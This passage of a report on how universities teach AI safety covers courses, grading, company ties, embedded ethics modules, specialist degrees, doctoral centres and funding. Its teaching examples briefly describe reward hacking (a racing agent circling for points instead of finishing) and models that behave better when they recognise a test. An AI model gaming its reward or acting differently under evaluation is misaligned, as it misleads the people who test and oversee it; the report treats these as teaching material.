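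IIT Kharagpur in India teaches one of the more technical courses. Its *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists jailbreaks, interpretability, watermarking and "unlearning", or removing particular knowledge from a trained model. The course also has the most traditional assessment, with 60 percent for two exams, 25 percent for two programming assignments and 15 percent for attendance, which staff take at random. In Canada, the Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety* is a shared graduate course for 2026–27, graded on a final project. Its reading list includes lecture notes from Toronto, Cornell and Harvard, so new lecturers no longer have to build a course from nothing.

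UCSB ran *AI Alignment* in the winter quarter of 2026, and the University of Massachusetts taught an alignment course in the spring. Neither Harvard nor Stanford seems to have published an autumn 2026 edition of its course. One Harvard student had wondered in the evaluation whether the course would run again. A course that depends on one enthusiast can easily disappear, even when students like it.

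### Grading when AI can write the code

Barak encouraged his students to use generative AI as much as they could, and warned them in the syllabus that he would expect more ambitious projects in return. This is realistic preparation for the job, but it makes marking hard. A working program used to be decent evidence that a student understood the experiment, but an AI agent can now write the program and often the report too.

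The Harvard staff looked for tasks that were hard to do but easy to verify. Re-creating the main figure of a published paper fits well because the marker can compare the two figures side by side. The required twist was meant to make students do more than point Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the paper's existing code. Rinberg thought the assignment was decent for the time but suspected that better tools might make it too easy.

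That has probably happened for the replication itself, since a published figure with public code should be easier to reproduce than the engineering that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did without help. The twist holds up better, because those agents were much weaker at drawing conclusions. Unfortunately, it also takes the longest to mark. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the marker has to read closely and decide whether the students' conclusion follows from their results.

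Other universities have taken different approaches to students' use of AI. The University of Massachusetts' *CS 690S* allows it for everything except frequent short quizzes in class, which count for 20 percent of the grade. The quizzes cover the readings and homework, and students who have not relied too heavily on AI should not need to revise for them. A UChicago course on language models allows AI tools if students disclose them, and encourages heavy use for projects. Disclosure is useful, but markers cannot tell from it what the student understood.

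Shibaura's written reports are more vulnerable to chatbot use than Harvard's. A chatbot can draft a two-page risk plan in minutes, and there is no experiment to check it against. The presentations offer some protection because classmates ask questions. Princeton's debates probably offer more, since a critic who has not understood the paper will struggle to answer its defenders.

A sensible combination would be a modified replication followed by a short oral exam. The examiner could ask each student why the group chose a particular setting and what would happen if it changed. Ten-minute exams for a class of 70 would take about 12 hours of staff time.

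### Teachers with ties to AI companies

The most serious objection to Harvard's course is that its lecturer, Barak, also works for OpenAI. He disclosed this in the syllabus, invited students to take concerns to him, the other staff or the university, and encouraged them to use models from several companies. He wrote that he would count it as a success if graduates worked on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. A few weeks into the term, he admitted he was not sure how well he was handling the conflict of interest, partly because he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI.

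Together, the syllabus and *Learnings from AI safety course so far* name eleven outside speakers he brought in: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, one from Google DeepMind and three from independent research organisations (METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research). They came from a fair range of employers, but eight of the eleven worked for companies that build the systems under discussion.

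One student complained in Harvard's evaluation that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student also wanted more chances to challenge the guests and thought putting almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. This was a minority view, since 27 of the 29 who answered said they felt comfortable expressing controversial opinions. But students can feel comfortable doing so and still never hear the strongest case against the companies. Some respondents to the second survey also wanted more time to question speakers and contested claims.

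Readers of Rinberg's account also argued about the course's ties to OpenAI. One feared that a course so close to the company would dismiss the danger of AI systems that improve themselves, but Barak had spent a whole class on that subject, with readings on how fast such self-improvement might go. Another reader thought the ties acceptable as long as the lecturer made clear that many reasonable people consider working at a leading AI company irresponsible. That reader worried more that people who are very concerned about AI rarely get the academic posts that would let them teach.

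Banning lecturers with company ties would be a mistake while so few people can teach the subject, but requiring them to disclose those ties is not enough. Universities could borrow Princeton's format and assign students to criticize a company's paper, ideally with its author present. They could also let someone without company ties choose part of the reading list.

Company sponsorship raises a similar question. UCSD's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) gave students access to a model-training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, and stated that sponsorship does not influence grading, content or academic policies. Free computing is less worrying than a company paying a lecturer's salary, but students who learn on one company's tools may well keep using them.

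### Famous guests and tired assistants

Rinberg concedes that Barak's connections helped the Harvard course, but thinks a very similar one could be valuable without well-known guests. Barak did not want to rely completely on guest speakers, because he wanted classes that built on each other rather than a series of "canned talks". When he mentioned having more luck getting speakers from OpenAI, a reader replied that cold emails often work in this field. Remote talks went better than Barak had feared, partly because all the students sat in the same room.

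The same people can speak at only so many courses. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic lectured at Harvard, Stanford and Princeton in 2025, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appeared on the programmes at Harvard and Oxford, but most courses will have to do without them. Harvard and Stanford have put many of their recordings online, so a lecturer elsewhere could assign a recorded talk and use the class to discuss it.

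Staff time is harder to replace. Rinberg stresses that he spent a great deal of time on the course, and most project groups chose to meet him because he knew the most about safety. One student wrote that a single hardworking assistant had devised the assignments while the other staff were "rather tuned–out". Rinberg also wrote a long list of project ideas, but only about five of the 23 projects came from it. He expects later editions to need less work because the structure now exists.

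Money was a much smaller problem. Harvard offered up to about $500 for each final project and $50 per group for the midterm. The total would have been less than $13,000 if every group had claimed the maximum, and most used much less. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, responded to Rinberg's account by inviting other universities to apply for help with administrative costs. A grant can pay for an assistant's hours, but the university still has to find someone who can judge the quality of safety projects.

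Rinberg also doubts that the course would have worked as well for ordinary undergraduates. Staff gave loose instructions and played down grades, an approach that relied on students wanting to learn. A university that opens the same course to everyone will need clearer marking criteria and probably more staff.

### Presenting risk without discouraging students

In *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, a lecturer preparing to teach an AI safety course for the fourth time lists five ways it can go wrong. Most had not happened in the lecturer's own classes, so they are warnings more than findings.

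The first is that students come to see alignment as a lost cause, because the problem sounds too hard and the time too short. The suggested remedy is to teach current work and show students how they could join it. This can go too far, because students also need to know which problems remain unsolved.

Students may also be baffled if a course presents AI as a threat to humanity without any background. The lecturer therefore starts with the history of AI and the old argument between researchers who wrote explicit rules and those who built networks that learn. Technically minded students sometimes get more excited about building powerful systems than about making them safe. For them, the lecturer recommends plenty of examples and language that people in industry would use.

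Others ask why the course isn't about sexist or racist algorithms. The lecturer replies that these are a form of misalignment that is already happening. This answer fits Amazon's recruiting tool, but not every question in AI ethics, because a surveillance system can do exactly what its owner wants and still be wrong to use.

The last failure is leaving students with no next step. The lecturer suggests linking the material to the students' main subject, often psychology or economics, and recommending further courses, careers or activism.

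The Harvard students' comments show little despair. One student left with "cautious optimism", and another called AI safety the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it. Students more often complained that the material was too speculative, which none of the five warnings quite covers. More practical work would probably help, because students would find it harder to dismiss a failure as speculation after producing it on their own laptops.

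## Teaching safety inside required AI courses

Most students on AI degrees will probably never take a dedicated safety course, so they have to learn about safety in courses they take anyway. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026), a large survey of AI-related courses, looked for ethics rather than safety. It collected 955 publicly available syllabi from top American universities and found AI ethics in 83 of them, or about 9 percent. It then examined those 83 for topics, teaching methods, learning objectives and assessment. Most were technical courses that gave ethics one or two sessions, commonly on bias, privacy, transparency or social impact.

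Such counts depend heavily on what the researchers accept as ethics. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) states its rules clearly. The researchers gathered 3,395 computing syllabi from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and reviewed them by hand. If a course's title and description did not mention AI ethics, they searched its learning outcomes for related themes, such as fairness, privacy or the safety of intelligent systems. A single session was enough for a course to count, but only 75 courses (2 percent) did. The American share may be higher partly because the American survey covered only AI-related courses.

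Only about 12 of the 75 Indian courses (16 percent) covered AI safety and robustness, out of 3,395 courses overall. None of the 75 syllabi described an assessment specifically on AI ethics. However, fewer than half of the institutions published detailed syllabi, and lecturers who post their materials may teach differently from those who don't.

An ethics count is only a rough guide to safety teaching, because many ethics sessions include no safety and some safety teaching goes uncounted. For example, a lecture on why image classifiers fail in bad weather is safety teaching, but the syllabus may list it as "generalisation". Hooper (2026), in *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, sorted 285 topics from 24 AI ethics syllabi and put nine in a category for hypothetical future AI. That category excludes present-day safety problems, so nine is not the total number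 of safety topics.

Surveys of whole degrees give much higher figures. *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff, 2026) found that 55 percent of American computer science programmes require ethics in some form. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'*, a review of 250 programmes worldwide, found that 33 percent require an ethics course. Both figures are compatible with the 9 percent, because a student takes dozens of courses and only one of them has to cover ethics.

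### Embedded EthiCS at Harvard

The best-known model for embedded teaching is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, which began in 2017. It grew out of two electives, one on privacy and one on the design of intelligent systems. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) recalled in *Embedded EthiCS* that even students who cared about ethics quickly lost sight of it when they had a technical design task. The founders hoped to make ethical reasoning a habit by teaching it in many courses instead of one.

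Each participating course gets a teaching assistant from philosophy, usually an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher. The philosopher and the course's professor choose a topic already on the syllabus that raises an ethical problem, and develop case studies for one or two class sessions. The philosopher leads those sessions, writes an assignment and decides how to assess it. The philosopher, the regular assistants or the students grade the assignment, depending on class size.

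In the machine learning module, for example, students discussed an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. They compared two theories of discrimination and applied them to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. For the assignment, they designed a fair hiring algorithm and defended their choices.

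One doctoral student wrote the modules for the first four courses, and 14 courses had taken part after three semesters. Grosz and colleagues learned that professors had to attend the session themselves and mention the topic at other points in the term. The assignment also had to count towards the grade, even if only slightly, or students would not take it seriously.

The programme has since put more emphasis on AI. The Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) describes a module about a 2023 accident in San Francisco. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car, which dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Students discussed how to design and train systems for situations nobody can predict, which is a safety topic even though the programme calls it ethics.

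Some students have been unimpressed by Harvard's Embedded EthiCS modules. *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, a 2023 article by Lattman in Harvard's student newspaper, describes a module in a programming course. About 50 of the course's nearly 200 students turned up, and the philosopher teaching the module spent the first 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible". Lattman left with no idea how to foresee or prevent harm, and answered the essay question by writing that she would not make a harmful design choice. A member of Harvard's student AI safety team told her that the questions were too easy, and another student said the machine learning module had little to do with the course.

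Others enjoyed the modules, and one professor had connected his module to the course with a homework problem on modelling fairness mathematically. But Lattman's complaint is serious. Technical safety material could answer it by letting students practise hazard analysis and careful testing, which are ways of foreseeing harm.

### What researchers have measured

Most evidence on embedded modules comes from student surveys. In Harvard's pilot, over 80 percent of students in every course agreed that the sessions were interesting. *Enhancing University Curricula with Integrated AI Ethics Education* (2025) reports that students became more confident about discussing and applying AI ethics after one- to three-week modules in seven courses, from art to chemistry.

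The University of Toronto has studied the question for longer. In *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded that a few modules over a degree may be enough to sustain students' positive attitudes and confidence in their abilities. They also called for more research on whether such programmes work. The university is less cautious on its programme page, where it claims that the team's research "confirms the effectiveness and impact" of the modules.

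Attitudes and confidence matter, but a student can gain both without getting better at finding flaws in a system. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, note that the field lacks robust evidence on which ways of teaching AI ethics work. A department that teaches machine learning in several parallel classes could produce such evidence for safety teaching by adding a safety module to half of the classes and, a term later, giving every student the same flawed evaluation to criticise.

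### A machine learning course with safety built in

A typical required course in machine learning might cover supervised learning, reinforcement learning and evaluation. A lecturer could add a safety session to each part, using mathematics the students already need.

In supervised learning, the safety topic is distribution shift, which occurs when a model is used on data that differ from its training data. Students normally test a model on a held-back part of the dataset. Those data come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks, so the test cannot reveal them.

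In a standard exercise, a model learns to sort images of handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The lecturer flips a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognises every digit will score only 75 percent. The lecturer then colours the images red or green so that colour matches the label 90 percent of the time. When colour and shape indicate different labels, colour is right three times out of four, so the model that best fits the data ignores shape.

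This model scores 90 percent on the held-back images. When the lecturer changes the colours so that they match the label only 10 percent of the time, its score drops to 10 percent. A model that had learned shapes would still score 75 percent. Students try to repair the colour-following model, perhaps by retraining it on randomly coloured images, and then test it on a colour pattern they did not use for the repair.

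In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward misspecification means the reward doesn't match what the designer wanted, as with the boat in CoastRunners. In a much simpler racing game, students can calculate when circling earns more reward than finishing.

Suppose finishing the race takes five steps, earns 10 points and ends the game. Each lap of circling takes four steps and earns 1 point, with no limit on the number of laps. Programs of this kind usually multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, which is less than 1, for every step of delay. Finishing is worth 10γ⁵, and circling for ever is worth γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ⁴).

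| Discount factor | Value of finishing | Value of circling | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 24.4 | Circle for ever |

The reward is equally wrong in both rows, but the mistake has no effect until the program looks further ahead. Students should remember this when someone argues that a reward is fine because a weaker system behaved well with it. For the assignment, each group rewrites the reward and hands it to another group, which looks for a new loophole. The groups also record how many races the program finishes, but never use that number in training.

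### How much a clean test proves

The evaluation session deals with rare failures. Suppose a model goes through n tests without once doing something dangerous. Let p be the true chance of failure on each test, and assume that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for another. The chance of a completely clean run is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

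(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By this rule, 300 clean tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. An evaluator needs about 30,000 clean tests to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. The true rate might well be zero, but 300 tests are too few to show it. At a million requests a day, a rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 failures daily, and even 1 in 10,000 would mean 100. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 tests.

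Tests in AI evaluations are often not independent, because it is easy to produce many that are nearly the same. If an evaluator has a chatbot reword each of ten prompts 30 times, the total is 300 tests. But if the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the evaluator has learned no more than from ten tests, and the upper bound is about 26 percent. Tests can also share a hidden condition. For example, an evaluator who runs all of them while the model's web search is down will learn nothing about failures that involve web search.

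Even independent tests are a poor guide to real use if they don't resemble it. Attackers keep trying requests until one works and then repeat it, so their requests are not a random sample. A model may also behave better when a prompt is recognisable as a test. Developers who fix each failure and rerun the same 300 tests will eventually get a run with no failures, but by then they have fitted the model to those tests, so the rule no longer applies.

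A good exercise is to give students a company's claim of "300 tests, no failures" with the full list of prompts, many of them near-copies of each other, and ask what the company can honestly claim. An exam question on this takes a few minutes to mark, much less time than an essay on responsibility.

### Embedded teaching or a dedicated course?

The best argument for teaching safety inside required courses is that it reaches many students, but enrollment can overstate how many. The programming course that Lattman took had nearly three times as many students as Harvard's safety course, but only about a quarter of them attended the ethics session. Lecturers can mostly solve this problem by putting the material in a graded assignment or the exam.

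A dedicated course can teach safety in much more depth. Three sessions can teach students to distrust a high test score or a convenient reward, but they leave no time for a replication or for a project that fails and has to be restarted, so they won't prepare anyone to work as an evaluator.

According to *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the University of Amsterdam required every student on its AI master's degree to take a technical course on topics such as fairness and transparency, with a focus on reproducing research. Making a whole course compulsory allowed the university to reach every student and teach these topics in depth. A compulsory safety course could do the same, but it would take a place in the degree that could go to another subject.

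Embedded teaching is much quicker to start. Matthew Kopec, who directs Embedded EthiCS, told the Harvard Gazette that a university can add modules to existing courses without waiting for new staff or course approvals, and that his team needs a week to train others to do it. It also needs fewer people. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that one faculty member and a group of postdoctoral fellows delivered the modules. Even so, Harvard's professors now want more than the programme can supply.

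Safety modules should depend less on visiting experts, because an ordinary machine learning lecturer can already do the calculations above. Lecturers would still need good exercises and readings. More than 90 percent of the Indian courses that covered AI ethics listed no materials specifically for it. Lecturers' willingness seems to be a smaller problem. *Who Teaches AI Ethics?* (2026) surveyed 91 American computing instructors and found a strong inclination to include AI ethics, though several barriers persisted.

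The usual objection to adding safety to a required course is that the syllabus is already full. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, replies that every computing course is short of time and that many have found room for ethics anyway. He argues that effective modules are short and use the technical material around them. For example, a lecturer who has just proved a theorem about the limits of checking software can spend 15 minutes on companies that promise perfect checks. This is a fair reply, but the lecturer still has to take those 15 minutes from other material, and knowing that other courses made room doesn't tell us what their students missed.

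The objection is weaker for safety than for ethics, because distribution shift, reward design and testing are already part of machine learning. Lecturers can save more class time by changing the homework. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethical Computing and Practice* (2026), for instance, includes an assignment for a language-processing course in which students examine who created a dataset, how they created it, and what it should not be used for. The last week of term is the worst time to teach safety, because it will be the first topic cut when the course runs late.

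A university that can't afford both embedded safety teaching and a dedicated course should start with embedded teaching, because it is cheap and reaches people who will build AI systems without thinking of themselves as safety specialists. But it should not then tell employers that it trains safety specialists, because they need the dedicated course as well. Students will get more from that course if they already know the rule of three.

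### Should safety and ethics be taught together?

People who want to teach safety and ethics together point out that many failures, such as Amazon's recruiting tool, involve both. Weuts and colleagues base a course plan on this idea. The plan sorts failures by their source, which can be the data, the goal, the model's ability to generalise, the way people use the model, or the oversight, and it covers bias alongside misspecified goals.

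Teaching the social and technical sides of AI separately can also leave students with an incomplete explanation of harm. *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six courses in detail. Those with strong social criticism often failed to explain the technical causes of harm, while those with strong technical content paid less attention to governance and communication. Courses built around cases or projects combined the two best. Six courses are too few to settle the matter, but combining safety with ethics is also practical. Many degrees already require ethics, so safety could share that time instead of needing a separate place in the curriculum.

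The main argument for teaching safety separately from ethics is that combined courses tend to neglect safety. Only about one in six of the Indian courses with AI ethics covered safety and robustness. Ethics is also a very broad subject. Barkhuff told Georgia Tech that the ethics curriculum "is not well defined right now" and listed policy, privacy, surveillance, philosophy, inequality, justice and human rights among its popular topics. A department could add one lecture on safety to that list and consider the subject covered. Safety and ethics also need different teachers, since few philosophers want to derive confidence bounds and few engineers can teach moral philosophy well.

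Ethics lecturers have their own reasons to be wary. A course led by safety engineers may reduce questions of justice to choosing which number to improve. A mathematical result included in Harvard's machine learning module shows the limits of this approach. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score cannot be equally well calibrated for both groups and also make errors equally often in each. A court cannot determine through testing which kind of fairness to give up. Time spent on hypothetical disasters may also take attention away from people whom AI systems are harming now.

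Safety and ethics can share cases, as long as students get separate marks for each. Suppose that 30 of the 300 clean tests were in a minority dialect. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent for users as a whole, but about 10 percent for speakers of that dialect. Calculating these bounds is a safety skill, while deciding whether the company may release a product it has tested so much less thoroughly for one group is an ethical question. A student who argues the ethical question well should still lose marks for getting the 10 percent wrong.

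## Degrees, certificates and doctoral centres in AI safety

No university seems to teach a bachelor's or master's degree mainly in technical AI safety yet. The University of Florida is developing a master's that comes fairly close, and the University of York has run a four-year doctorate in safe AI since 2024. Other universities have added a safety course to a broader AI degree, opened short certificates, or announced degrees in AI governance.

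### Master's degrees and certificates

The University of Chicago's new master's in applied AI, which starts in autumn 2027, will make safety compulsory. Students on the nine-month programme will take five electives and four core courses, including one on "AI security, safety and governance" (University of Chicago, *UChicago launches new master’s degree in applied AI*, 2026). They will all spend far longer on safety than an embedded module allows. But security, safety and governance could each fill a course, and none of the electives named so far, such as quantum computation and asset management, covers safety in more depth.

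Safety has a smaller or less clearly defined place in other AI degrees. The University of Florida's *UF College of Medicine launches AI in biomedical and health sciences master's* (2026) lists "AI ethics and alignment" among the courses in a degree due to open this autumn. Responsible AI is a core module worth 15 of the 180 credits in King's College London's online master's pathway, *Applied Artificial Intelligence for Security*. King's also offers a four-year AI degree whose modules are all "underpinned by safe and trusted AI", according to the Complete University Guide's *Artificial Intelligence* entry. An applicant can't tell from that phrase how much safety the degree contains or whether any of it is examined. The University of Maryland (2026) announced specialisations in ethics and in law, policy and governance for its new arts degree in AI, but mentioned no safety course in that degree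 or its technical one.

A graduate certificate is a small group of related courses, so it takes a university much less work to offer than a degree does. Certificates in this area date back to at least 2021, when Jones (2021), in *GSU Launches Graduate Certificate Program in Trustworthy AI Systems*, reported on one at Georgia State University. The University of Florida plans to build its master's in AI safety from three certificates of three courses each, according to its *Education* page. The Safe AI certificate covers topics from risk assessment to building provably safe systems. The other two cover the ethics of new technologies and the governance of AI within organisations, within countries and worldwide. Students who complete all three and a final project with a company will earn the two-year degree, which the university was still developing in August 2026.

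Florida describes this as the first interdisciplinary master's in AI safety, and it may well be. Only three of the nine courses are about technical safety, and these also have to cover its philosophical foundations. The degree will probably suit someone heading for governance or a company's risk team better than a future evaluator.

Two British universities announced governance degrees in 2026. Imperial College London's business school and computing department will jointly teach an MSc in AI, Economics and Policy from September 2027. Lee and Singleton, in *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree focused on AI’s economic and policy*, call it the first in the country to combine technical AI training with economics, law and governance. FE News' *Imperial launches first master’s degree to focus on the economic and policy* lists AI governance analyst and regulation specialist among the jobs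 it is meant to lead to. Students can complete a research project or an internship. The internship is probably more useful, because many candidates for governance jobs lack experience of government.

Oxford followed in October with an MSc on governing AI. Some of the hardest questions about AI concern accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026). Britain already had master's degrees in AI ethics. Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* reported that Cambridge planned a part-time one for October 2021. Edinburgh also has an MSc in data and AI ethics.

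| Programme | Safety content | First students |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, MS in Applied AI | One core course out of nine courses | Autumn 2027 |
| Florida, MS in AI Safety | Three "Safe AI" courses out of nine, plus a project | Still in development |
| Imperial, MSc in AI, Economics and Policy | Mainly governance, law and economics | September 2027 |
| Oxford, MSc on governing AI | Governance | Unclear |
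| York, PhD in Safe AI | The whole degree | September 2024 |

### How a doctoral training centre works

Traditionally, a British doctoral student applies to one supervisor and works largely alone on one project. A centre for doctoral training instead admits a group of students each year and trains them together for part of their four years. The students share classes and often an office, but each still writes a thesis. When UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, invited bids for AI centres, it expected each to have around 20 to 40 supervisors and at least 50 students.

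The University of York, which taught safety engineering long before AI safety, runs a doctoral centre called SAINTS. Applicants don't need a supervisor or a research proposal. They submit a form and a statement of interest, which staff assess without seeing names. Shortlisted applicants attend an interview and a round-table discussion, where staff watch how they work with others, according to the university's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. This admissions process makes it easier for people with no contacts in the field to apply, but unlike Harvard's homework, it doesn't test whether they can train a model.

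The University of York's SAINTS doctoral centre takes about 12 students each September and aims to recruit 60 over five years. They come from subjects such as computer science, law, philosophy and health sciences, and anyone who can't program takes a week-long boot camp first. According to the university's *SAINTS CDT* guide for applicants, students spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork, and are assessed both individually and in groups. Colin Paterson, who leads the training, said in the university's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that the modules should allow such a mixed group to "speak the same language".

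Suppose a lawyer and a computer scientist both want to study what happens when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. The lawyer has to learn what the software can detect and how much warning it gives. The computer scientist has to learn when a court would find a driver or manufacturer negligent. If they learn this separately, each may design a project with a fatal flaw that the other could have pointed out.

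Students define their projects in detail only after the centre has offered them a place, and a team of supervisors from several disciplines then guides the work. They also go on "research exchanges", placements with one of more than 30 partners, including companies, regulators and charities. One partner, the air traffic control company NATS, handles about 2.5 million flights a year. It is researching AI tools to support its controllers and needs people who can show that such tools are safe enough to approve.

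Students at Manchester and Cambridge's joint centre spend the first year on a taught programme in machine learning and the next three on research, according to the UKRI AI CDT in Decision Making for Complex Systems. York's students start research sooner, but a philosopher there has only about six months of intensive teaching to learn how AI systems work.

### What happened at King's and Imperial

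Britain's earlier safety centre, in Safe and Trusted AI, was a partnership between King's College London and Imperial. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) describes a plan to train around 65 students in five yearly cohorts, starting in September 2019. The fifth cohort has since joined, and Meroño Peñuela advertised 12 funded places for 2022 on a mailing list, so recruitment seems to have stayed roughly on plan.

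Students in the STAI CDT registered at their main supervisor's university but trained together. Besides their own research, they did a group project with industrial partners, entered a hackathon based on the partners' problems and could take internships, according to the centre's *PhD programme* page.

The STAI CDT specialised in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules in an explicit language that a computer can check. One of its listed students uses this approach to make reinforcement learning safer. Suppose a warehouse robot must never enter a lane while a person is in it. A researcher can write that rule in temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or eventually happen. A separate program, called a shield, then blocks any move that would break the rule, whatever the robot has learned. The guarantee fails if the robot's sensors miss the person, but the researcher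 knows what the guarantee depends on.

A large language model has no such list of rules to check. The centre made its plans years before ChatGPT was released, and some of its students have since moved to newer subjects. One works on the interpretability and robustness of language models. Another presented a method for testing models that write code (STAI CDT, 2025).

There is little evidence on what graduates do next. Six spoke at the centre's retreat in summer 2026 (STAI CDT, 2026). One had worked in a start-up, another had run a project funded by ARIA, a British government research agency, and the other four had taken postdoctoral posts, one of them funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is encouraging, but the centre presumably invited graduates who had done well, and six is fewer than one in ten of the planned total.

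The first four cohorts at King's and Imperial have now reached the end of their four years, but full figures on what their graduates went on to do do not seem to be public. Publishing how many of them work on AI safety would provide the best evidence yet of what a specialist doctorate achieves. York can't provide comparable figures until at least 2028, when its first full-time students are due to finish.

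### Who pays for doctoral students

Doctoral centres are expensive. In October 2023, UKRI awarded £117 million to 12 AI centres, following an earlier £100 million round, and partners promised another £110 million in cash or in kind. The announcement gave no separate figure for York, but an equal share of UKRI's money would be just under £10 million, or about £160,000 for each of York's 60 students.

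York's was the only one of the 12 centres with "safety" in its name, although Heriot-Watt's centre for dependable robotics and one of Edinburgh's, for trustworthy language technology, cover related topics. UKRI (2023) had shortlisted 32 bids in April, including an unsuccessful one from King's for a centre in safe, trusted and responsible AI. According to King's College London, the university now runs a doctoral programme under the same name, with staff from computing, law and digital humanities. It apparently does so without a UKRI centre grant. A university with fewer resources might have had to stop training safety researchers after losing the competition.

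Students with funding from outside a centre can also join its activities. King's offered at least four such "aligned" places in 2024, according to the STAI CDT's *Apply Now* page. Expanding this way costs much less than starting a new programme because the extra students join existing classes.

The largest recent change is in students' pay. York previously advertised a tax-free stipend of £20,780 a year. For 2026–27, it offers £31,000 to students who pay British fees and £21,000 to everyone else, according to *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, WeAreDevelopers' copy of York's advertisement. British students will get about 50% more than before, which should make it easier to turn down a job in industry. International students gain almost nothing, and the centre has a limited number of funded places for them.

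Companies pay for some doctoral students too. Mace AI, a Miami company that attacks its customers' AI agents to find weaknesses, is funding one student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety in 2026–27. *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (UVA School of Data Science, 2026) describes the fellowship as renewable. A doctorate takes several years, so a student whose funding must be renewed each year may hesitate to publish something the sponsor dislikes. The university could remove that worry by promising to fund the remaining years itself.

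### Arguments over a specialist degree

Supporters of a specialist degree can argue that it gives students more time. Several students on Harvard's course wanted longer for their final project. On a two-year master's, a student could write a safety case, have classmates critique it, and spend another term revising the argument and the tests behind it. It seems obvious that students would learn more this way than in a single course. It is much less clear whether they would learn more than on an ordinary machine learning degree followed by a fellowship, and nobody has been able to compare the two because there are so few specialist graduates.

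A safety degree might also give its graduates a recognised professional identity. Employers would find a degree title useful if it reliably showed that a graduate could analyse hazards and test a model, but at present it would not, because York's doctorate and Florida's planned master's have little in common. A fellowship project may also be just as good at showing the research taste that AI safety employers look for. Companies such as NATS may care more about formal training, because their systems need approval before use.

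Universities say that demand is strong. *MSc in Data and AI Ethics 2025-26 Entry*, from Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures, states that many organisations lack expertise in data and AI ethics among their technical and policy staff, and Imperial cites growing demand for its graduates. Both universities are advertising their own degrees, so applicants should ask how many employers have hired for these roles.

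Staffing is a stronger argument for doctoral centres. Harvard's course depended heavily on one professor and one hardworking assistant. York's centre has a manager, a coordinator, a careers lead and separate leads for training, law and responsible AI, so it could carry on if any one of them left. But UKRI wanted supervisors in place before it awarded the money, so its grants mostly help universities that already have experts.

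One argument against specialist degrees is that nobody has settled what they should contain. The centre at King's and Imperial focused on symbolic AI in 2019, and a master's syllabus built around the same subject would have looked badly dated by 2023. A doctoral centre can adapt because new students bring new projects, but a taught degree may need fresh approval to replace its core courses.

Experts also disagree about which dangers matter. York's reading list for applicants includes well-known papers on machine learning safety, yet Ana MacIntosh, the centre's director of operations, said in its partnership newsletter that she was "not concerned" that AI systems and robots would "run away by themselves". She doesn't do research on the subject, and her colleagues may disagree. But many people at AI companies consider loss of control the main reason for safety work and would design a very different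 degree.

Graduates may also be too specialised. Someone who starts at York in September 2027 will finish in 2031, and by then there may be less junior technical work, as employers expect. Skills such as statistics, programming and hazard analysis should remain useful in other industries, and York's students also have a degree in another subject to fall back on. An 18-year-old starting a bachelor's degree in AI safety would not have that second subject, so universities should be most reluctant to create AI safety degrees at that level.

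Specialist degrees also take years to produce graduates. Approval alone may take a year or two before teaching starts. York's bid was on the shortlist in April 2023, its first students arrived in September 2024, and the last of its 60 students should finish around 2032. Even if nobody drops out, it will produce about 12 graduates a year, while technical AI safety was already growing by an estimated 125 people a year in 2025.

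For most universities, a compulsory safety course followed by a certificate is a better start than a degree. Florida's three-part design lets staff rewrite the Safe AI courses without changing the rest. A university could offer a similar certificate to people who already have a machine learning degree, and find out whether employers hire those who complete it before deciding whether to build a master's around it.

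## Student groups, open courses and research fellowships

Fellowships train far more people than doctoral centres such as York's. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish an AI safety fellowship in 2026, roughly twice the number working in the whole field in 2025, according to the main count. Students often reach these fellowships through a reading group, open course or bootcamp that can fit around an ordinary degree.

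### Before a fellowship

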